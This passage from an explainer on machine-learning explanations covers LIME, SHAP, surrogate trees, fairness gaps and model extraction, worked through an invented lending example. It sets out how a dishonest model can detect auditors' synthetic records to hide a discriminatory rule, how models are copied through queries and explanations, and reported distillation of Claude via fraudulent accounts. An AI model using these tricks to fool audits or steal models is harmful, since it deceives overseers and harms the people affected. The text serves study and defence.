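Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is far from linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and showing the user the result. LIME also generates the copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's output.

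To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. The models had to be simple so that the right answer was known, which makes the result weaker evidence about complicated models. LIME has also exposed real faults. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy on web pages from elsewhere was 57.3%. Even if LIME's coefficients are imprecise, a developer can use them to find a suspicious pattern and then check it by other means.

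### SHAP: dividing the output fairly

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S have the person's own values and the rest are unknown. With M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ (over sets S without i) [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of adding the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the output when input i joins S. The Shapley value of i is thus the average change in the output from adding i, across all possible orders (six for three inputs).

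Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the case for using this rule. They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of contributions, and that only one such sum has three properties:

- local accuracy: the contributions and the base value add up to the model's output;
- missingness: an input that is absent gets zero;
- consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall.

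The terms in that sum are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee also showed how to compute them by running LIME's regression with a different, specific set of weights.

The theorem determines how to divide the output once v is fixed, but not what "unknown" should mean. SHAP uses the expected output given the known inputs. In practice, programs often replace the unknown inputs with values from a background set of records, as if the inputs were independent. The background set could be all past applicants or a single baseline applicant.

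### Ben's contributions

Ben has an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one year at his address, and his margin is −4. Each row of this table compares him with a different baseline applicant whom the lender would approve.

| Baseline applicant | Baseline margin | Income | Debt | Address | Ben's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 60, d = 10, t = 5 | 20 | −10 | −4 | −10 | −4 |
| i = 50, d = 12, t = 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −4 |
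| i = 60, d = 10, t = 1 | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

All three rows add up and are correct, but the first attributes the refusal to more than one factor, the second attributes it entirely to the address, and the third leaves the address out. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing its address rule could compare recent movers with other recent movers, and Ben couldn't tell this from an attribution that omitted the baseline. The lender therefore has to state the baseline. If it compared everyone with a settled applicant, its letters to all 60 refused recent movers would show −10 for the address, whereas nearest-counterfactual letters mentioned the address to only about 44 of them. But the −10 wouldn't distinguish the 20 people who would have received a loan without the rule from the 40 whom the lender would have refused anyway.

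Using all applicants as the background is still a choice, and it makes the contributions depend on who applied. With 100 recent movers among 1,000 applicants, the threshold T averages 21, so Ben's threshold of 30 contributes −9 and Ana's threshold of 20 contributes +1. If half the applicants were recent movers, the average would be 25 and Ben's address would contribute −5, although neither he nor the rule had changed.

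The contributions also depend on which output the lender explains. Suppose it explains the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, against the baseline in the first row. The baseline applicant would still be approved with any one or two of Ben's three values and refused only with all three, so by symmetry each input contributes −1/3. Debt therefore accounts for a third of the refusal, compared with a sixth of the gap in the margin.

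Philosophers and lawyers have objected to this freedom of choice. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that explanations of a model's decision are almost never unique. For example, Integrated Gradients can explain an input only relative to a reference point. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call such after-the-fact explanations "insincere-by-design" because they may not give the reasons that produced the decision. This criticism applies more to LIME's made-up slope for the address than to the table, whose figures follow exactly from the lender's formula. The table's weakness is that someone has to choose the comparison.

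### When methods disagree

Practitioners often get conflicting attributions when they explain a prediction with several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried when methods gave different top features, ranked features in a different order, or gave a feature opposite signs. They paid little attention to differences in the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

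Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and signed rank agreement also requires the same position and sign. They then compared six methods on several models and four datasets. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 COMPAS defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven. It was stronger still on news text, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, when both used the same large patches.

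Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For Ben's margin, the gradient (the rate of change with each input) is 1 for income, −2 for debt and 0 for the address, so debt ranks first and the address last. In the first row of the table, income and the address tie for first and debt is last, but neither ranking is wrong. The results on the COMPAS data fit this reading. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, both measure slopes, and they agreed strongly. Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input values both combine slopes with the size of the inputs, and they also agreed strongly. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

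Users do not seem to resolve disagreements between explanations by asking which question they want answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists, in 86% of responses they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods agree more. It treats disagreement as something a developer can control, but takes no position on whether the explanations are good. Two methods can agree and both be misleading, so greater agreement is useful mainly if it comes from a simpler model.

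### Hiding a rule from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP test a model on invented records, which a dishonest lender can exploit. The lender's form records whole years, but random noise produces applicants who have spent 1.37 years at their address. The lender's model could apply the address rule only to whole numbers, so the rule would affect real applicants but LIME would not detect it.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a general version of this trick. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, then combined two models:

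e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a discriminatory model and ψ is an innocent-looking one. In the tests, f used only race on the COMPAS and US communities crime data, and only gender on the German credit data. ψ used a single unrelated feature. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the attack displaced race or gender from the top rank.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
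|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool. With two unrelated features in ψ, the attack displaced race in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. The combined model built to fool SHAP also made the same decision as f on only 75% to 91% of real records, while the one built to fool LIME matched f every time. The attacker has to know roughly which method the auditor will use, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

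A cryptographic commitment would not stop this attack, since it guarantees only consistency. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites proofs that a company can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes results for gradient-based methods in which a tiny change to the input barely changes a neural network's prediction but drastically alters the attribution.

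Recent work partly addresses this problem. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the attack on COMPAS data and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias substantially better than either alone. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested AXE, a measure of explanation quality, which always scored the correct explanation above the disguised ones. In the ten experiments of *Rule of Thumb* (2026), LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception, while the paper's own method, which explains a system using partial information, identified it correctly. These results are encouraging, but the attack was designed for LIME and SHAP, and they don't show what would happen if an attacker targeted the new methods instead. For the lender's rule, an auditor could avoid the problem by submitting only realistic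 records, such as Ben's own with two whole years at the address.

### What an attribution cannot tell

Even an accurate attribution doesn't show whether a small change would help, though Ben might read "income −10" to mean that earning a little more would. Suppose a second lender's score falls by one point for each extra thousand of income from 50 to 55, then rises by three points per thousand from 55 to 60. The score at 60 is ten points higher than at 50, as at Ben's lender, so SHAP reports −10 for income at both against a baseline of 60. Yet earning 2,000 more would raise Ben's score at his own lender and lower it at the second.

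Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs of models exist very generally. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the gap between the output and the average baseline output, and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the contribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model near a case, such as "the output rises with income" and "it falls". Then

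specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of choosing the second when that is true. A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the family of possible models can vary in the required way, as neural networks can, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods are accurate. It is also a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods in ordinary use. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well each method could show whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.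 SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on the three image datasets.

A study of clinical trials concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the estimated benefit to patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this does not follow in general. An attribution still correctly gives how much the output differs from the baseline's and how the Shapley rule divides that difference among the features, but they show that this rarely answers the questions people use attributions to answer.

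Their remedy is to query the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a small change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test raises no false alarms and finds over 90% of real effects, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. Answering Ben's question about a second year at his address takes one extra query.

Other researchers have studied when attributions are informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones, and conjectures that a model has useful local explanations everywhere only if it is already simple. If so, attributions work best on models that a person could nearly read without them, which supports Rudin's case for readable models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that single-feature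 attributions can fail even for very simple functions when some features are correlated, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. Ben's letter could then report −14 for his finances and −10 for his address. Grouping loses detail but avoids dividing credit between correlated inputs.

### Similar cases and influential cases

Attribution and counterfactuals are both what Edwards and Veale call sensitivity-based explanations. Edwards and Veale list three other types of subject-centric explanation, none of which includes weights or recommended changes.

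A case-based explanation shows the training records most similar to the person's own. The lender might show Ben a past borrower with an income of 49, a debt of 12 and one year at the address, who failed to repay. Ben can then challenge the comparison, since he may know of a difference that the form doesn't record. The explanation also shows when the model is extrapolating, as it would be if the most similar past borrower had twice Ben's income.

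However, the lender chooses the distance measure that determines which cases count as similar, as it does for counterfactuals. Resemblance also doesn't show that a record affected the decision. A trained model like the lender's no longer uses past cases, and Ben's near-twin may have made no difference to the formula.

Influence estimates address that gap. The influence of past borrower k on Ben's case is

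influence(k) = f(x) after training on all the records − f(x) after training on all except k

where x is Ben's record. Computing this exactly requires retraining the model once for every borrower, so researchers usually approximate it from the gradients and curvature of the training error. The approximation works well for simple, smooth models and less reliably for large neural networks. The most influential borrowers may look nothing like Ben. If the address rule comes from recent movers who defaulted, one of them might have had an income of 90.

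Unlike the other forms, influence estimates can show which records a rule came from, but they can miss a rule that rests on many records. If 200 defaults support the address rule, deleting any one of them will hardly change it, so each will have an influence near zero. Someone would have to remove the whole group to see its effect.

Both forms expose other people's data. The borrower with an income of 49 did not agree to appear in Ben's letter, and a neighbour might recognise the combination of income, debt and moving date. Influence estimates are more intrusive, because they single out particular people's defaults as a reason for Ben's refusal. The lender could show averages or invented typical cases instead, but Ben could not check these against real cases. Attributions can avoid exposing other people's data, since the baseline applicant can be fictional.

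### People who got the same decision

A demographic explanation describes the people the system treated similarly. Edwards and Veale cite a program that recommended tourist attractions, where a poor explanation does little harm. For a loan, even the choice of percentage matters. Suppose recent movers and settled applicants have the same finances, but the lender refuses 60 of the 100 recent movers and 360 of the other 900 applicants. It could tell Ben that 14% of the people it refused had moved recently, compared with 10% of all applicants. Or it could tell him that it refused 60% of recent movers and 40% of everyone else. Both statements describe the same decisions, but the second makes the difference in treatment much easier to see.

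Such a profile can show Ben a pattern that no explanation of his case alone would reveal, and it might lead him to other people with the same complaint. But it doesn't identify the cause of the pattern. If recent movers are mostly young, the profile will show that the lender refuses many young people, even though the model never sees anyone's age.

Profiles of large groups expose little about any individual. The risk of exposing individuals grows as the lender makes the profile more relevant to Ben, because only three or four recent movers may have an income near 50 and a debt near 12. If a lender announces that it refuses most applicants from one neighbourhood, it may also damage the reputation of everyone who lives there, including people who never applied.

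### How reliable the decision is

A performance-based explanation gives the person the model's confidence in its decision or its error rate for similar people. In the invented example, Ben could learn that the model's error rate is 28% for recent movers like him, compared with 8% for settled applicants. This doesn't explain why he was refused, but it gives him good grounds to ask for a human review.

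Edwards and Veale suspect that people who ask for explanations are often unusual cases, though in 2017 they knew of no empirical research on this. An applicant who finds a decision strange may well have a record that is rare in the training data, and simplified explanations tend to lose accuracy on rare cases first. If Edwards and Veale are right, a warning that the model is unreliable for someone may be more useful to that person than a simple list of weights.

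Conformal prediction lists the possible outcomes for a case and guarantees how often such lists will include the true one. Suppose the lender's system also estimates each applicant's probability of repaying. The lender takes 99 past loans that it did not use for training and gives each an error score, which is one minus the probability the system assigned to the actual outcome. For a 90% guarantee, it finds the 90th smallest score, say 0.70. For a new applicant, it lists every outcome with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If the system gives Ana a 25% chance of repaying, her list contains only "default". If it gives Ben 45%, his list contains both outcomes, so the lender can't rule out either at this level of confidence.

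If applicants resemble a random draw from the same population as the 99 loans, the list will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, however bad the underlying model is. But this rate is an average over all applicants, so it can be lower for some groups. For example, 92% for 900 settled applicants and 72% for 100 recent movers average to exactly 90%. The lender could calibrate the two groups separately if it has enough past loans to recent movers.

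The figures reveal more about the lender's weaknesses than about anyone's personal data, unless the group is so small that an error rate reveals who defaulted. The 90% guarantee also does not cover Ben, because the 99 calibration records are past loans and so all come from people the lender approved. The lender refused Ben, so he is not a random draw from that population.

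## Rebuilding a model from its answers

Someone who can only submit records to a model and read its outputs can still describe the whole model by training a second, readable model on those outputs. This query-based reconstruction produces a global surrogate, which covers every input, whereas LIME fits a separate small model around each case it explains. Someone could also use the same queries to build a working copy of the model that its owner did not intend to share.

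### TREPAN: a tree grown from queries

A decision tree classifies a record by a series of questions, such as whether income is at least 50. A program usually grows the tree from a table of past cases. It finds the question that best separates the outcomes, splits the cases by their answers, and repeats this within each part. Each split leaves fewer cases, so after a few questions the program may have only a handful on which to base the next one.

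In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik noted that this shortage disappears when the aim is to imitate a trained neural network, because the network, which they call an oracle, will classify any made-up record. Their method, TREPAN, dates from the mid-1990s and has five steps.

1. Submit the training records to the network and replace the known outcomes with the network's answers. The tree should imitate the network, mistakes included.
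2. For each unfinished leaf n of the tree, compute f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Here reach is the share of records that end up at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network agree. Work next on the leaf with the highest f.
3. If fewer than 1,000 records reach that leaf, invent more. Draw each field at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to the leaf, and let the network classify the results.
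4. Choose the question that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by turning it into a condition of the form "at least m of these n statements are true".
5. Declare a leaf finished once there is 95% confidence that the network puts at least 95% of the records there in the same class. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

The rule in step 2, which Craven and Shavlik call best-first growth, favours large groups. A leaf that 300 of 1,000 applicants reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, while a leaf that 40 reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. TREPAN therefore works on the larger leaf first, and may hit its size limit before it gets to the smaller one. Step 3 draws the fields separately, so, like permutation importance, it can produce applicants whom no lender would ever see.

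Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Network's mistakes that TREPAN repeats |
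|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

The trees that learned from the network predicted the real outcomes better than the trees that learned from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter task. The trees that learned from the network were also smaller. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's tree, which learned from the network, had ten questions, compared with 155 in C4.5's tree, which learned from the data.

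The last column does not come from Craven and Shavlik, but it follows from their figures. Each task has two classes, so whenever the network and the tree disagree, exactly one of them is right. The share of cases on which both are wrong is therefore

(100% + fidelity − network's accuracy − tree's accuracy) / 2

For heart disease, the network was wrong in 15.5% of all cases, and the tree gave the same wrong answer in 13.9%. For promoters, the network was wrong in 9.4% of all cases, and the tree gave the same wrong answer in only 3.75%. The promoter tree therefore agreed with the network on only 40% of the network's mistakes, compared with 86% of all cases. That tree is least reliable for people who ask for an explanation because a decision was wrong.

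### The diabetes tree

Deeks's main example of a decompositional explanation comes from *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017). The paper uses a method much like TREPAN to extract a decision tree from a random forest that predicted the risk of type II diabetes from 384 features of a patient's record. The method generates artificial patients from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the real ones, which preserves some of the correlations between features. The paper also proves that, as the number of artificial patients grows, the extracted tree converges to the one that the same procedure would build with unlimited queries.

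This guarantee covers stability but not fidelity, since the tree it settles on can still differ from the forest. In practice, the trees are not fully stable either. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest, using 20,000 invented patients for each estimate, and found that an average of 67% of the corresponding questions matched between two trees, compared with 25% for an older method. Two experts using the better method could therefore show a court trees that differ in about a third of their questions.

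Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned a low diabetes risk to those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician knew of no medical link but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might also have acted on their diabetes risk. Bastani and colleagues checked the data and found that, in this group, patients with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that followed the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from people whose risk was low because they were getting it. A list of the forest's 40 most influential features would not have revealed this problem, because it included none of these diagnoses.

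The tree mirrored the black box's outputs. Deeks writes that it "effectively mirrored the computations", but the method never looks at those. The forest was a poor predictor. It scored 0.24 on F1, a measure that combines the share of high-risk labels that are right with the share of real cases found, and has a maximum of 1. Since 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, a program that labelled everybody high-risk would have scored about 0.21. The tree was therefore useful for finding a fault in the forest, but not for predicting who gets diabetes.

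Deeks also imagines a product-liability case in which a decision tree reconstructs the choices of a self-driving car. The court would need the tree to be right about the few seconds before one crash, which high fidelity over thousands of hours of ordinary driving would not establish.

### What average fidelity hides

TREPAN's stopping rule can make it miss the lender's address rule. Suppose that the lender's form gives i − 2d as a single figure and that recent movers and settled applicants have the same finances. (If the form listed only i and d separately, the tree could only approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase, because each of its questions concerns one field.) The best opening question is whether i − 2d is at least 20. The lender refuses all 400 applicants below that mark and approves 580 of the other 600 (96.7%), so the leaf passes the 95% test and TREPAN would probably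 stop. The finished surrogate is "approve if i − 2d is at least 20".

| Group | People | Surrogate agrees with the lender | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |
| Less than two years at the address | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Recent movers whom the lender refused | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Recent movers refused only because of the address rule | 20 | 0 | 0% |

All 20 errors involve people like Ben. A stricter stopping rule would find these errors, but the person running the program would have to choose that rule, and would have no reason to after seeing a result of 98%.

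The surrogate would also mislead a regulator who used it to look for discrimination. It approves 60% of recent movers and 60% of everyone else, whereas the lender approves 40% and 60%. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, show how such a mismatch arises. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, let the gap be the difference between two groups' approval rates, and let the error be the surrogate's output minus the model's. Then

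surrogate's gap − model's gap = mean error in group A − mean error in group B

With recent movers as group A, the left side is 0 − (−20) points and the right side is 20 − 0. A surrogate reproduces a model's unfairness only if its errors shift the results in the same direction and by the same amount in both groups, which overall fidelity does not guarantee.

Edwards and Veale feared that simplified explanations would fail unusual people, or "rare birds", most. Two teams published relevant measurements in 2022.

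Balagopalan and colleagues used four datasets, covering income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. On each they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, explained both by several methods, and compared fidelity between sexes or racial groups. Average fidelity always exceeded 85%, but it was lower for some groups. The largest gaps for global surrogates occurred when they explained a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar. A decision tree's fidelity was 11.5 percentage points below average for the racial group with the lowest fidelity, and that of an additive model (a sum of one curve per feature) was 13.5 points below. On the reoffending data, no global surrogate was more than a point below its average for either group. LIME did worse than the global surrogates in some settings. Its largest shortfall from average was 21.4 points, again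 on the law students, and on the income data its fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women.

Giving every group equal weight in the surrogate's training data did not reliably narrow the gaps, and in one case it widened them substantially. A technique that gives extra weight to cases a first attempt got wrong narrowed LIME's gaps for the neural network on three of the four datasets.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, studied explanations of single cases. One of their tests adds a little noise to every feature except the five that the explanation ranks highest. If the prediction changes a lot, the explanation has missed something. The size of this change differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and method. Across all their tests, 30 of 162 comparisons showed significant differences, while about eight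 would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The differences are therefore probably real, though far from universal.

The two teams got different results for SHAP because they measured different things. Balagopalan and colleagues found no gap between groups when SHAP used every feature, while Dai and colleagues found it among the methods most prone to gaps. SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's output, for everybody, so a test of whether the explanation reproduces the output cannot find a difference. The groups did differ in whether SHAP's top five features were the ones that mattered.

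These results only partly support Edwards and Veale's fear. Both teams compared sexes and racial groups rather than common and rare records, and neither studied who asks for explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. Still, the measurements show that average fidelity can hide poor fidelity for one group, so anyone who publishes a surrogate should also publish its fidelity for each group.

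### Whether to explain a black box at all

Rudin would rather avoid surrogates altogether. If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, Rudin argues, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody can know which, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. A surrogate also gives people two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions", which is more accurate. One alternative to COMPAS is a readable model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes and predicts re-arrest equally well.

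Part of this argument is too strong. Anyone who can query the lender's model can run it and the surrogate on Ben's record, see that one refuses and the other approves, and reject the explanation. This check makes it easy to find errors in the surrogate's output, one case at a time, but it does not find errors in its reasons. For Ana, the two models agree and the surrogate's reason, that her i − 2d is below 20, happens to be the true one, but their agreement alone would not prove that.

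The most common reply is that readable models often predict less accurately. Deeks says this, as do Bastani and colleagues. Babic and Cohen share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but warn that a readable model may be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather face the choice between readability and accuracy openly than hide it behind such explanations.

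Craven and Shavlik's figures suggest a way to make the choice easier. On heart disease, TREPAN's tree was only 2.7 points less accurate than the network, whereas the tree that C4.5 learned from the data was 13.5 points less accurate. A hospital could discard the network after training and let TREPAN's tree make the predictions. The tree would then need no surrogate, and its explanation would be exact. On the four tasks, this would have reduced accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 points. A hospital might reasonably reject that loss, but it is much smaller than the usual comparison implies, which supports Rudin's position.

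Surrogates are easier to defend as tools for finding faults. The diabetes tree led Bastani and colleagues to a suspicion, which they then confirmed in the data and in the forest itself. If the tree had been wrong, they would have lost little time. But if a lender sends Ben a reason taken from a surrogate, he can't check it against the data or the model, and Rudin's objection still applies to that use. For developers, a surrogate that looks harmless, such as the one without the address rule, is also only weak evidence that the model is harmless.

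### Copying the loan model

An outsider who builds a surrogate looks for the function in some set H that best matches the model's outputs. The surrogate can serve as an explanation if H contains only readable functions, but if H contains every function, the surrogate is a copy that may be as opaque as the original.

Suppose a rival can submit invented applications to the lender and learns only whether each one succeeds. The rival fixes the debt at 12 and the time at the address at five years, and looks for the lowest income that the lender accepts, in whole thousands from 1 to 128. Each query can halve the possibilities, and 2⁷ = 128, so seven queries are enough. The lender approves an income of 64, refuses 32, approves 48, refuses 40, approves 44, and refuses 42 and 43, so the threshold is 44.

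A second search with a debt of 15 gives an income threshold of 50, so three thousand more in debt requires six thousand more in income. If the boundary is a straight line, it must be i − 2d = 20, and the fourteen queries have recovered the lender's weights exactly.

The copy is still the surrogate that ignores addresses, because the rival never varied t. One application with Ben's details would expose the error, since the copy approves it and the lender does not. Another search, with one year at the address, would find an income threshold of 54 for a debt of 12, showing that recent movers need a higher income. But the rival needs a reason to try either test, and may be satisfied with a copy that is right about 98% of applicants.

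Commercial services used to make copying easier than this. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied companies that let customers train models online and, in some cases, charge other people for queries. These services returned a probability along with each answer. For a logistic regression with weights w and constant b, the probability p satisfies

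ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

so each query supplies one linear equation in the unknown weights, and a model with n inputs normally takes n + 1 queries. In tests on two live services, Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree based on German credit data with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes, and a logistic regression that predicts incomes with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes. Each copy matched its original on every input they tested. They attacked only models that they had trained themselves, as stand-ins for other people's.

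Withholding the probabilities slowed the copying but did not prevent it. With class labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that agreed with several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. On one of the services, prices for 1,000 queries started at between 10 cents and 5 dollars, depending on the subscription, so the copying did not take the "significant financial resources" that Edwards and Veale had supposed.

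### When explanations make copying easier

Edwards and Veale argued that explanations obtained by querying a model would be little help to someone trying to copy it. Most such explanations concern one person, so a reconstruction based on them would work only for similar people. They added that if a readable surrogate were as accurate as the original, nobody would need the original.

The first reason holds for a person who receives one letter, but a rival can ask about many records and choose them to cover the whole range of applicants. The second reason assumes that the copier wants something readable. A rival can use the answers and explanations to train another opaque model without losing anything.

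A counterfactual letter is especially informative because the nearest approval usually lies on the decision boundary. According to Ben's letter, a debt of 10 would have been enough. This gives one point on the boundary for recent movers, which would otherwise take a whole search to find. A letter to another recent mover with a different income gives a second point. Two points determine a straight line, so the two letters replace 14 queries.

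An attribution can reveal still more. The one that compares Ben with a baseline applicant (income 60, debt 10, five years at the address, margin 20) gives −10 for income, −4 for debt and −10 for the address. Ben earns 10 less than the baseline applicant, so each thousand of income is worth one point. He owes 2 more, so each thousand of debt takes away two points. The baseline margin then implies a threshold of 20 for somebody with five years at the address, and the −10 for the address puts Ben's threshold at 30. A rival who guesses that the model adds up its parts can work out the formula from this one letter, except for the point between one and five years at which the threshold drops. Ben needs the baseline to interpret the figures, but it also lets a rival turn them into weights.

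*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) gives general results of this kind for explanations that report gradients. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a single explanation reveals all of them. For a neural network with one layer of h hidden units, a number of gradients and ordinary outputs proportional to h log h is enough to recover an equivalent network with high probability, if its weights meet a certain condition. With class labels alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to d × h, where d is the number of inputs to the network, so explanations reduce the number of queries by a factor of roughly d. In experiments, practical methods also needed far fewer queries when explanations were available.

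Edwards and Veale's view holds for a surrogate that a company publishes once, because a rival who downloads a TREPAN tree gets only the tree, which is less accurate than the original model and may omit parts of it. The view fails for explanations given on demand, especially when the model is simple. An owner could limit the number of explanations per customer, but this works only against rivals who cannot open more accounts. Keeping a model secret may also matter less than its owner believes, and how far the law protects such secrets is a separate question.

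### What copies and explanations reveal about people

Copying a model can expose its training records. Tramèr and colleagues found that some models, such as kernel logistic regressions, incorporate these records directly, so an outsider who extracts the model also recovers significant information about individuals.

Membership inference aims only to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That alone can be harmful. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was among them has learned the diagnosis. Attackers usually rely on the model's confidence, which in large models tends to be higher for records they were trained on than for similar new ones. The model's owner can hide the confidence by returning only a class label, but a SHAP explanation of the model's probability reveals it again, because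 the contributions and the base value add up to that probability.

Membership inference poses little risk to the invented lender, because its model consists of a few numbers fitted to all its past loans, and adding or removing one borrower would hardly change them. The risk is greatest for models large enough to memorise individual cases, which also most need explaining.

Edwards and Veale suggest using differential privacy to prevent what they call "over-explaining" to any one person. Differential privacy adds enough random noise that the result would be almost equally likely if any single record were missing from the data. This protects against membership inference but makes explanations less exact. It is not designed to protect the model. The lender's weights reflect a pattern in thousands of loans, and noise that hides one borrower can leave that pattern visible.

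### Disputes over copied language models

The largest disputes about copying concern commercial language models. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student is a surrogate for the teacher, but it is very large and nobody can read it, so it doesn't explain how the teacher works. Even a good imitation may reach its answers differently from the original, as the comparison by Chlenski and colleagues suggests.

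Companies commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is contentious. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against its terms of service (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). To enforce a limit per customer, a model's owner would first have had to detect those accounts.

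In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took up the complaint in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. They allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale also thinks that direct copying may be simple enough to stop, but that companies that buy other people's conversations with a model are much harder to catch.

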